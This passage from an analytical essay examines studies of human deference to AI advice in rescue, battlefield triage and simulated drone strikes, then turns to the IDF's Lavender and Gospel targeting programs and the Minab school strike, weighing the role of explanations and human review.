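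The explanations did not change the share of victims rescued, which was high throughout. The study did not score the quality of each decision, so it does not show whether people decided well when they took a decision back. Verhagen and colleagues say that people who saw consequences took on greater moral responsibility. Those people did take on more decisions, and in interviews some of them gave human responsibility as the reason, but some who had seen feature contributions gave the same reason.

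The lack of an effect on overall control may come from the way the researchers calculated it. They measured five parts of control:

- how well people felt able to direct events;
- how much they knew about the situation;
- how well they understood the robot;
- whether they intervened at suitable moments;
- how responsible they felt.

They scaled each part from 0 to 1 and took the lowest as the person's score. Someone with 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.4, and would still score 0.4 if the last figure rose to 0.9. Using the lowest part is reasonable, because a person who understands everything but cannot change anything is not in control. But understanding of the robot was the lowest part in 39 per cent of cases, more often than any other part. A list of consequences describes the fire rather than the robot, so it could hardly have raised the score in those cases.

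Participants generally understood the robots poorly. One version gave participants 71 per cent of the decisions and the other gave them 19 per cent, yet only 53 per cent of participants noticed a difference. When the more autonomous version kept a decision that scored 4.2 or higher, participants took it back only 27 per cent of the time on average.

The sample also limits how far the results apply. The researchers recruited the 72 participants from their university and personal contacts. Of these, 68 were between 18 and 34, and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree. An experienced firefighter might gain less from a list of consequences because she already knows them, or might notice sooner that the list omits one.

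These explanations also differ from the ones van der Waa and colleagues proposed, which would show what a person's instructions will make the software do. Verhagen's participants learned what each option might do to the people in the building. That information would be just as useful if the software had chosen its output at random, so it needs to be accurate, but its faithfulness to how the software works hardly matters. The researchers could write accurate lists because they had built the simulation. After a real missile strike, software would have to predict the consequences of treating one casualty before another, and its predictions might be as opaque as any other advice.

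### An adviser with the medic's own values

DARPA has tried another approach since 2022. Its programme In the Moment studies whether people will delegate hard decisions to software that shares their priorities. According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, the software is intended for high-stakes fields such as medicine, where experts disagree and the facts are ambiguous. Turek (2024), who managed the programme, defines trust as the willingness to delegate such decisions. The software is eventually meant to make decisions with no human in the loop, not just give advice.

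The researchers measure a person's values by presenting hard choices designed to reveal one attribute at a time. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of these scenarios for medical triage, including 12 on moral desert (the idea that people who are to blame for their injuries deserve less) and 8 on risk aversion. Each possible answer has a label, such as "high" or "low" risk aversion, so a person's answers together form a profile.

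Developers then have to make a language model choose in the same way. One method is to give it written instructions, as *ALIGN* (2025) does for military triage. To match someone with a strong belief in moral desert, the instructions tell the model to favour patients with more moral merit, such as those injured while helping others. To match someone with a weak belief, they tell it that it may go by medical urgency or other factors instead.

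The programme's evaluation team reports its results in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. The team measured four attributes:

- whether someone puts blameless patients first;
- whether they put members of their own unit first;
- how far they protect themselves from danger during triage;
- whether they go looking for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

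The results cover 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics. The researchers measured their attributes, then showed them decisions by an adviser matched to them, an unmatched baseline and an adviser chosen to differ from them as much as possible. Participants tended to trust an adviser more the closer its decisions were to their own. The correlation was 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

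The result for delegation looks stronger. Participants chose the matched adviser over the baseline 85 per cent of the time, and a one-unit rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75. But participants had to choose one of the two machines, and a medic could prefer one without being willing to leave a patient to either.

At the programme's launch, DARPA (2022) planned a harder test, in which triage professionals would choose among an aligned algorithm, a baseline and a human without knowing which was which. McVay and colleagues present only comparisons between the machines.

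Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials with military medics in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, Dstl measured the medics' attributes first at a desk and then in virtual reality. The medics then reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" who did or did not share their priorities, and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. Concealing this removes any prejudice for or against machines, but it means the trial can't show whether medics would knowingly delegate to one. Dstl had not published results when it described the trials in March 2026.

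In the Moment has moved on from triage. According to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, one of the program's contractors, the second phase deals with cybersecurity, where defenders must weigh keeping data secret against keeping systems running.

### Whether shared values can replace an explanation

In a DARPA-funded study, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested alignment and explanations together. They recruited 263 civilians online, none with medical training. Each participant made triage choices and then rated an AI that had made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Some participants could press a button to see an explanation, some saw it automatically, and others got no explanation.

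Agreeing with the AI's choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Having no explanation multiplied them by 0.64, but that result could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Showing the explanation automatically instead of behind a button made no difference.

In Smith and colleagues' estimates, removing the explanation lowered trust more when the person and the AI disagreed than when they agreed. It multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 when they disagreed and by 0.90 (0.64 × 1.41) when they agreed. This contradicts the paper's claim that explanations mattered most when the two already agreed. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, so the study shows little about how explanations combine with alignment between the person and the AI. The paper's warning against treating alignment as a substitute for explanation is better supported.

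One reason for that warning is that an agent can share a person's values and still get the facts wrong. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person should weigh an agent's values, its accuracy and the range of actions it can take before delegating to it. Delegating every kind of problem requires almost perfectly shared values and complete trust in the agent's knowledge, but delegating a particular kind of problem can make sense even when values differ a good deal.

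Suppose a medic could hand 100 casualties to either of two advisers. The first has exactly her priorities but misreads the injuries in 20 cases. The second misreads only 2, but in 10 of the remaining 98 it chooses differently than she would. If she counts every departure from her own informed choice equally, the first adviser does what she would want 80 times and the second 88 times. If she judged them on values alone, she would pick the first, which is the worse adviser. She could catch some of its mistakes if it listed the injuries it had recorded for each casualty, but its agreement with her priorities would not help her catch them.

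Alignment might even make such mistakes harder to catch. In the study by van der Waa and colleagues, people most often asked for an explanation when the software disagreed with them. An adviser built to agree with its user removes that reason to ask, and its remaining mistakes will tend to look like choices the user might have made.

The profile can also capture values that a medic should not act on. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers. An adviser that copied a medic's preference for her own unit could earn her trust by helping her break that rule, and she might not defend the preference if asked about it when she had time to reflect. McVay and colleagues found that their attribute scores predicted how people behaved in a virtual-reality emergency, which shows that the scores measure something real but not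 that people approve of how they behaved.

A survey in *Position* (2026) makes this distinction by describing an AI that reasons as the respondent would want to, given enough time and information. It also treats being easy to understand, being open to correction and reasoning like the user as separate properties that one system could combine. So a matched adviser could also state the facts it used, the likely consequences of each option and the profile it was following.

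The case for matching an adviser to its user is strongest where two experts know the same facts and still disagree. Explaining the software will not settle whether a soldier who caused the accident should wait behind the one he injured, and a medic may reasonably want an adviser that reflects her view. But the next medic may hold the opposite view. If each loads a personal profile, the same casualty could be evacuated at noon or left until evening depending on who is on duty. If a soldier died waiting, his family would need a better justification than that the software's advice matched the medic's view.

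## Simulated decisions to kill, and the place of emotion

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied advice on whom to kill, whereas the software in the triage experiments helped people decide whom to save. The advice came from a robot and was random.

A simulated drone flew itself to 12 places. At each one, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a picture meant enemy fighters, and a wavy line meant civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

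To make participants feel the stakes, the experimenters first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so nobody could protect civilians simply by never firing.

The robot told participants that it could process such images, that it might be wrong, and that the decision was theirs. In fact it could not process the images, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials, whatever the right answer was.

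Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment with 135 students at a Californian university and then with 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
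| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

About 72 per cent of the robot's objections were wrong, because the students' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time and, with only two possible answers, the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct one. Ignoring every objection would not have made a student less accurate.

The students showed some ability to tell their wrong answers from their right ones. Their averages imply that they gave up about 72 per cent of the wrong answers and 53 per cent of the right ones. The same calculation is unreliable for the online group, because it suggests that they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while the paper's statistical analysis found the opposite.

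Making the machine more humanlike made little difference. The students deferred equally to a life-size humanoid in the room and to a projection of it. Online, people reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers with an animated humanoid, 68.9 per cent with a talking box with cameras, and 65.1 per cent when the same box displayed its verdicts as text. Removing the face and voice from a military interface would therefore reduce this deference very little. People's opinion of the robot's competence mattered more. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, though they had never seen it get an answer right.

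No real harm was possible, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military target identification and was not particularly stressful. They did not recruit people with military experience. They chose pictures that would leave participants unsure, and once the symbol had gone participants had nothing to check, whereas an analyst can usually look at the footage again.

The experimenters told participants nothing about how the robot's software worked. A faithful explanation, that the software had not processed the pictures, would presumably have stopped participants from deferring to the robot. A fluent but invented one might have made them defer more.

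### What soldiers and cadets did

Studies with military participants have mostly found less deference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers play a gunner protecting a patrol. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger appeared and the trainee either shot or held fire. Some clips carried labels like those that recognition software draws around objects, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong.

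Ignoring the labels mattered because cadets made errors that a correct label could have prevented. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a camera or a rifle, which he aimed at the patrol. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper footage cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle but only 29 per cent when he had a camera, which means many cadets shot a man holding a camera. There is no sign that correct labels prevented these errors, although a study of 81 people could miss a modest effect.

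Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft's wings and tail and judge whether it was friendly. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, and the public in 9 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

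Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap between the cadets and the public. That is possible, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were more skilled from the start, getting 77 per cent right in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. They treat this as evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. That figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If they used all those rounds, the 45 per cent includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to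 change it.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI hardly mattered. So a single line about testing influenced the cadets without any explanation of how the adviser reached its verdict. The line was no guide to accuracy in this experiment, because the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random, but such a line shown to operators of a real system would have to be true.

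The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a system used to choose targets. Its co-author Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers rather than software, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed this difference. The experiments found no automation bias. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, attributes more thoughtful evaluation of the advice to "explainable AI" features.

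This is the best evidence so far that explanations affect how soldiers treat advice on killing, but it is not clear that the effect is good. An officer who refuses a strike proposed by software but approves the same strike proposed by a colleague is judging the source, which doesn't make the people near the target any safer. Removing that difference makes officers more consistent, but it could also lead them to approve more bad strikes along with the good ones. Approval rates alone can't show whether this has happened. Shereshevsky himself calls for caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

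Training and the evidence available may each explain part of the contrast with Holbrook's participants. Holbrook's robot and Dobos's briefing both warned of errors, but only Dobos's cadets seem to have acted on the warning. The cadets could see the stranger while they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a briefly shown picture. An officer who receives a name and a score from a database she can't search is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants than to the gunner's.

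### Whether feeling helps or harms

Holbrook and colleagues showed every participant the same distressing pictures, so we can't tell from their study whether feeling the seriousness of the decision made people more careful. But people who had just seen those pictures still deferred to a guess more than half the time.

Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, argues that emotions are indispensable to military judgement because empathy and caution help a commander notice what matters in a confused situation, and because they restrain violence. She adds that respect for humanity requires someone to accept responsibility for taking a life, to know their reasons and to be able to express them. She accepts AI as a tool, as long as people still make the judgements.

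The opposing view is that fear, anger and fatigue lead soldiers to kill people they should have spared, and that a machine adviser, which has none of these, can correct for them. Wilson grants that emotions can contribute to revenge killings and cruelty. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Probasco and colleagues list Aegis crews among the documented cases of automation bias, so operators of the same system can apparently trust it too much as well as too little.

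Wilson replies that opaque AI is arguably no more predictable than human behaviour. This is her weakest point, because trials can let people predict how even an opaque system will behave, as with the vision model that misses launchers under netting. It is much harder to arrange trials of how a tired and frightened crew will behave.

Her better argument is that some feelings prevent killing. It fits Holbrook's finding that participants who first judged a place to hold civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who first judged it to hold enemies. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. If they are right, that reluctance protected some simulated civilians from bad advice. But the experimenters did not measure emotion during the decisions, and participants calmly following the rule "if in doubt, don't fire" would have produced the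 same pattern.

Both sides could therefore accept a machine adviser that leaves the decision to a person, but they would disagree about whether it should also try to manage that person's feelings.

### Software that monitors its user

*Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities* (2024), a perspective article without an experiment, considers software that would estimate a user's emotional state from signs such as facial expression, posture and voice. If the user seemed too agitated to judge well, the software could warn the user, recommend a pause, or suggest handing over to someone else. Because worry can make people more thorough and empathy can make them more compassionate, the aim would be a balanced level of emotion rather than the absence of it, and the software could also flag too little. The right level would vary with the person and the situation. Until designers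 can set it individually, the article suggests, the software could compare users with the average reaction to a given situation or with their own usual reactions.

The potential benefit is real, particularly for air strikes that staff plan over several days, where a pause costs little. But there are several dangers:

- Current systems recognise the emotions of white, middle-aged Western men more accurately than those of other people.
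- Users already find it hard to contradict a machine when they must justify doing so. With emotion sensing, colleagues could dismiss their dissent as a symptom of stress.
- Software that knows how someone feels can choose the moment and wording most likely to sway her.
- As the software gains influence, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for the result.

The danger to dissent seems most serious in targeting. Suppose the analyst reviewing the truck by the warehouse notices two children at the door. Her voice tightens and she objects to the strike. The software detects agitation and recommends that a calmer colleague take over. Her distress may be impairing her judgement, or it may be a correct response to the children. Nobody can tell which from a measurement of her voice, so someone has to look at the footage. The risk would be lower under a rule that any objection stands until a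 second person has examined its grounds, whatever the software reports about the objector.

### Causes of the advice and reasons to kill

The causes of a recommendation do not in themselves justify killing, but they can be part of a justification. If the vision model called the truck a launcher because of its launch tube, and the truck has one, the tube is also part of the case for an attack, whereas tyre tracks would not be if the model had responded to those instead. A faithful explanation can therefore show the analyst whether the software relied on anything she could offer as a reason herself.

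However, the overlap covers only part of the decision, because the commander must still weigh the harm to civilians and decide whether to attack at all. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. A list of the features that identify the truck as a launcher does not include those reasons.

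Software could be built to offer justifications as well. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to such justifications. Over three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command post with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. Their five options ran from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

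The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same with a robot adviser (20 of 41) as with a human one (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended with their original answer. No comparison group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

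Cadets with the robot often denied that it had any moral standing. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Those who followed its advice usually gave its argument, that fewer people would die, as their own. So a machine's justification can influence people who say they don't trust the machine. The cadets could also state their reasons, as Wilson requires, but most abandoned them as soon as the adviser argued the other way. Tossell and colleagues recommend that such systems show competing values at the same time, which would at least make users consider the conflict before deciding.

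A more modest explanation would leave the justification to the analyst and give her material for it. Beside the word "launcher", the screen might show:

- The label rests on one drone pass in poor light. In trials under similar conditions, one such label in four was wrong.
- Eleven people have entered the warehouse since dawn and three have left. Two of those still inside appear to be children.
- The truck has left town every night this week. A strike on the open road after dark would probably endanger nobody else.

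Only the first item concerns the software's reliability. The other two concern the people at risk and the alternatives. Like the lists of consequences in the fire-rescue experiment, they need to be accurate, but they don't need to reflect how the software works. The software may be wrong about them too, so the analyst needs the footage behind the count. She also has to judge whether a launcher left alone until dark might kill more people than the strike would. But she now knows to consider that question, which she would not have learned from a heat map over the launch tube.

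### Living with the decision

Moral injury is lasting distress from having taken part in something one believes was wrong. Physical distance doesn't rule it out, because someone who watches a building on a screen before helping to destroy it may know a good deal about the people inside.

Machine advice could plausibly ease or worsen such distress. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine, often without realising it, because sharing the decision protects them from guilt. The triage volunteers who found it less morally burdensome to let software decide may have felt something similar. This protection is harmful if it leads people to accept advice they should have questioned.

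It may also not last. Holbrook's students who gave in to the robot rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 beforehand and 48 afterwards, so deferring had not settled their doubts. An operator who defers while still in doubt and later learns that the machine was wrong may blame herself for not resisting, and other people may blame her too. *In the loop, out of sync*, a study of medical triage, found that members of the public held a nurse about equally responsible for a fatal AI error whether she had to authorise each decision or only to intervene when necessary.

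None of these experiments measured moral injury, so they can't show whether machine advice changes it or whether explanations would help. A record of what the screen displayed might reassure an operator that her decision was reasonable given what she knew, but it might also show her that the warning about the children was on the screen.

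## Target lists in Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used a program called Lavender in the search for suspected fighters, and another called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in the search for buildings and other structures to attack. Intelligence officers have told reporters that they approved names from Lavender within seconds, but the army says its procedures don't allow this. Outsiders don't know for certain what the officers who reviewed AI-assisted target lists in Gaza saw or how long they had to look at it, both of which researchers control in an experiment.

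### The officers' account and the army's

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported anonymous accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The program was known to be wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

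The IDF told the Guardian, which had received the same accounts, that it had no AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether someone was one. A fuller statement, which the IDF (2024) updated in October 2026, describes both programs as aids for intelligence analysts. The two sides differ on almost every point that matters here:

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | IDF |
|---|---|---|
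| What Lavender produces | Potential targets for assassination | Cross-referenced intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
| How officers checked a name | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was male | Independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an intelligence officer |
| Whether they had to examine the machine's reasons | No, nor the raw intelligence | Nobody may identify a target from the database alone |

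Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. His account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's reply to the Guardian. The army may mean that the scoring tool and the Lavender database are separate, or that software only suggests people and an analyst "identifies" them, but on either reading a program that scored people existed.

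However, Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the army used these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. Most of the evidence published since is further testimony. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary of that name, for which they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers. Some of the testimony had already appeared in their earlier investigations, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

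The IDF answered that nobody could verify who the witnesses were. It later added that they mostly knew only the early, intelligence stages of a longer process, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026). In November, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* described alleged army documents about facial recognition. If genuine, these documents concern another tool and don't show how Lavender scored anyone. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in 2024 by RUSI, a London defence institute, pointed out that outsiders could not fully judge the claims without access to the systems, and this is still true.

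### How software could learn to score a person

The tool in the 2023 presentation used "positive-unlabelled learning". The developers started with a small group of people whom the army already believed to be militants, and a much larger group without labels. The software identified characteristics more common in the first group, then searched for them in the second. The unlabelled group included both civilians and militants the army hadn't found.

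One standard way of handling this uses a simple correction. Let s be the probability that someone with a certain set of characteristics is already on the known list, and let c be the share of all militants who are on it. If the known militants are typical of the rest, the probability that this person is a militant is

m = s / c

Suppose that 5 per cent of people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are on the army's list of known militants. If the army knows one militant in ten, 50 per cent of people with that pattern are militants. If it knows one in five, 25 per cent are. The army can only estimate what share of militants it knows, so the same data can support very different conclusions about the same man. Nobody has published the method the IDF used.

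No one has published the full set of characteristics that Lavender uses. Human Rights Watch draws on a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, which describes a similar "target machine". The book's examples of characteristics include having suspicious contacts, sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Fortune (2024) relays reports that the known group Lavender learned from included civil defence workers. If so, the software may have learned to find people who resembled rescuers.

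The result is a score from 1 to 100. Woodcock and Rehak, who have written a paper on Lavender and the law, describe the score differently in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Woodcock, a lawyer, says it is the probability that a person belongs to or is close to a militant group. Rehak, a computer scientist, calls it a statistical likeness to known cases. Rehak's wording is safer because the score, like the confidence score for the launcher, may not be a true probability.

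Officers reportedly chose the score above which a person became a potential target. The choice affects how many names are wrong, as an invented population of a million adults, 30,000 of them militants, shows:

| Threshold | Militants above it | Others above it | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24,000 | 3,000 | 11% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 9,000 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold adds 9,000 names, and 6,000 of them are wrong. An error rate measured at one threshold may therefore not hold for a longer list made with a lower one.

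### Two hundred hours

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working ten hours a day would finish in just over two days. If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 errors. A check that the person was male would have missed every wrongly listed man, so even if a quarter of the 3,700 were women, 2,775 errors would have remained.

These figures are rough. The 37,000 is the highest number reported, not a count of people attacked. The 20 seconds comes from one officer, and it isn't clear what he and his colleagues counted as an error.

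The length of the list alone did not force the army to keep the checks so short. Spending half an hour on each name would have taken 18,500 hours. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the army's targeting directorate has hundreds of soldiers and analysts. Two hundred of them, working ten hours a day, could have finished in a little over nine days, though they also had other work.

The demand for targets was probably a bigger constraint. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and the prime minister asked why it wasn't 5,000. By 10 November 2023, after 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about one every three and a half minutes. That count covers all targets, whether or not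 software suggested them. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that armed forces that choose to shorten the time for verification can't use lack of time as an excuse.

Ben Daniel concludes that AI supplied the means for killing on this scale. But he also recounts an exchange in which the chief of staff said he lacked approved targets, and the prime minister reportedly answered that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings bombed. This complicates the claim, because a government with that attitude might have caused much of the destruction without software. Ben Daniel is more persuasive when he argues that the tools made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Attaching an explanation to every name could add to that appearance, since each file would contain reasons whether or not anyone had read them.

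### What an officer could read and check

No public account describes the reviewing officer's screen in any detail. The IDF's closest equivalent to requiring an explanation is its rule that an analyst must independently examine the "basis and validity" of a Gospel suggestion in light of the sources behind it. The analyst must therefore be able to find those sources, but the rule does not specify what the software must display. The IDF describes no similar duty to examine a Lavender score, presumably because it says Lavender makes no prediction that would need explaining.

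Suppose that the software had shown a feature attribution. In this invented case, a man has a score of 91:

> The starting value is 12. Sharing a chat group with two known militants adds 34, changing phones four times this year adds 22, calling a known militant adds 15, and changing address twice adds 8.

An officer can read this explanation in 20 seconds, but she can't check it in that time. She would have to find out that the chat group belongs to the residents of an apartment block, that the man repairs and resells phones, and that the known militant is his brother-in-law. Finding out any one of these might take longer than the time allowed. An officer can check a person's sex in seconds from a name or a voice, which may be why officers came to check only that.

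Even a faithful attribution would leave open whether the man is a lawful target. By the IDF's definition, he is one if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. Sharing a chat group meets neither condition, though it may be evidence of membership. The +34 doesn't show how strong that evidence is. The numbers would also be the same if the known "militants" whose data shaped the score were really civil defence workers.

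The score also doesn't show who is in a house when the bomb falls. Abraham's sources described another tool, "Where's Daddy?", that alerted them when a marked man entered his family's home, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function. Phones change hands, especially in a war, and Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too inaccurate for such strikes. Abraham and Szor say that in many cases the target was not there.

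Some short explanations might still have helped by giving the officer a reason to stop. She could read a warning in a few seconds, such as "Only phone records link this man to the armed wing", "Three of the five most similar known cases are civil defence workers", or "This phone was last confirmed as his in March". She wouldn't need to check the warning before setting the name aside for someone with more time, though she would need much more information to approve a strike. Such warnings would work only if the army let officers set names aside and didn't press them to approve more targets.

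### Buildings

Outsiders know less about the Gospel than about Lavender. According to RUSI, the targeting directorate combines drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements, among other material. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably learns from examples in much the same way as Lavender. A suggestion about a building may be easier to check than one about a person, because an analyst can look for a tunnel entrance or a rocket launcher in recent images.

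Press reports also list the family homes of suspected militants among the Gospel's targets. If Lavender wrongly flagged the person, an explanation that the building is "the home of a suspected militant" repeats that error as a fact about the building. Another reported category is "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. The IDF's own rules require a target building to contribute effectively to military action, regardless of why the software proposed it.

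### If analysts did verify

On the army's account, Lavender is more like a summary that cites its sources than a classifier, because it gathers existing intelligence in one place where analysts can open it. Such a tool could prevent mistakes, for example by showing that a phone now belongs to someone else. On that account, the 37,000 names might have been people for analysts to research, and a 10 per cent error rate would matter much less if the analysts found the errors. The IDF told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced collateral damage.

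The army's point about later stages also deserves weight, because an intelligence officer may not see what happens after he passes on a name. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that air force and legal officers take part, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. Diverting a missile protects bystanders, but it doesn't help a man whom the army has wrongly identified. To catch that mistake, someone at a later stage must check his identity again.

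Many of the IDF's denials concern what its directives allow, and busy officers can depart from directives. That would explain only some of the disagreement between the two accounts, because Abraham's sources say the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. In addition to the doubts anonymous officers shared with +972, The Washington Post found a debate among senior officers about whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post.

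The army could settle much of this with records that it probably holds:

- Access logs from the first weeks of the war would show how long officers kept each file open and whether they looked at the underlying intelligence.
- The directives then in force, with any orders that relaxed them, would show whether officers had permission to skip the check.
- The training examples, the thresholds on each date and the test behind the 10 per cent figure would show what kind of people the software looked for and how often it was wrong.
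- The IDF says that its assessments after strikes led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Matching those to the original files would show how often the person killed was the person named, and whether he was a fighter.

An investigator might start by counting the names that analysts rejected. If a tenth of the list was wrong and analysts verified each name properly, they should have rejected roughly 3,700 of the 37,000, including many men. If they rejected hardly anyone except women, the officers' account is probably right.

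## The Minab school strike and the Maven Smart System

Outsiders can't trace any particular mistake in the Gaza target lists back to the data behind it. Journalists have done much of this tracing for an American missile strike on a school in Iran, and the mistake they found was an old database entry rather than a fault in a model's reasoning.

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Staff had just told parents to collect their children because the war had begun. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

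Other counts differ. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' early figure of 168, and The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) repeated the higher figure in a letter of 13 July, although the local prosecutor had by then lowered Iran's count to 156, including an unborn child. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reached the same figures as Airwars. The Airwars count is the safest minimum because the group's researchers looked for independent sources for the names.

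### What Maven does

Maven began as a set of computer-vision models for drone video. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that its engineers expected the models to alert analysts whenever an object of interest appeared. This worked, he said, but it wasn't enough while analysts still had to turn between eight unconnected screens and assemble their findings in PowerPoint. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, brings that work into a single program:

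- It joins satellite pictures, radar, reports from human sources and other data.
- It shows points of interest, including possible military targets, and moves them into a queue for commanders to consider.
- It suggests which targets to strike first and pairs them with weapons, taking account of practical matters such as fuel.

ABC 17 News describes a Palantir video in which Stanley demonstrates the queue and calls it "revolutionary". In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) writes that Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes.

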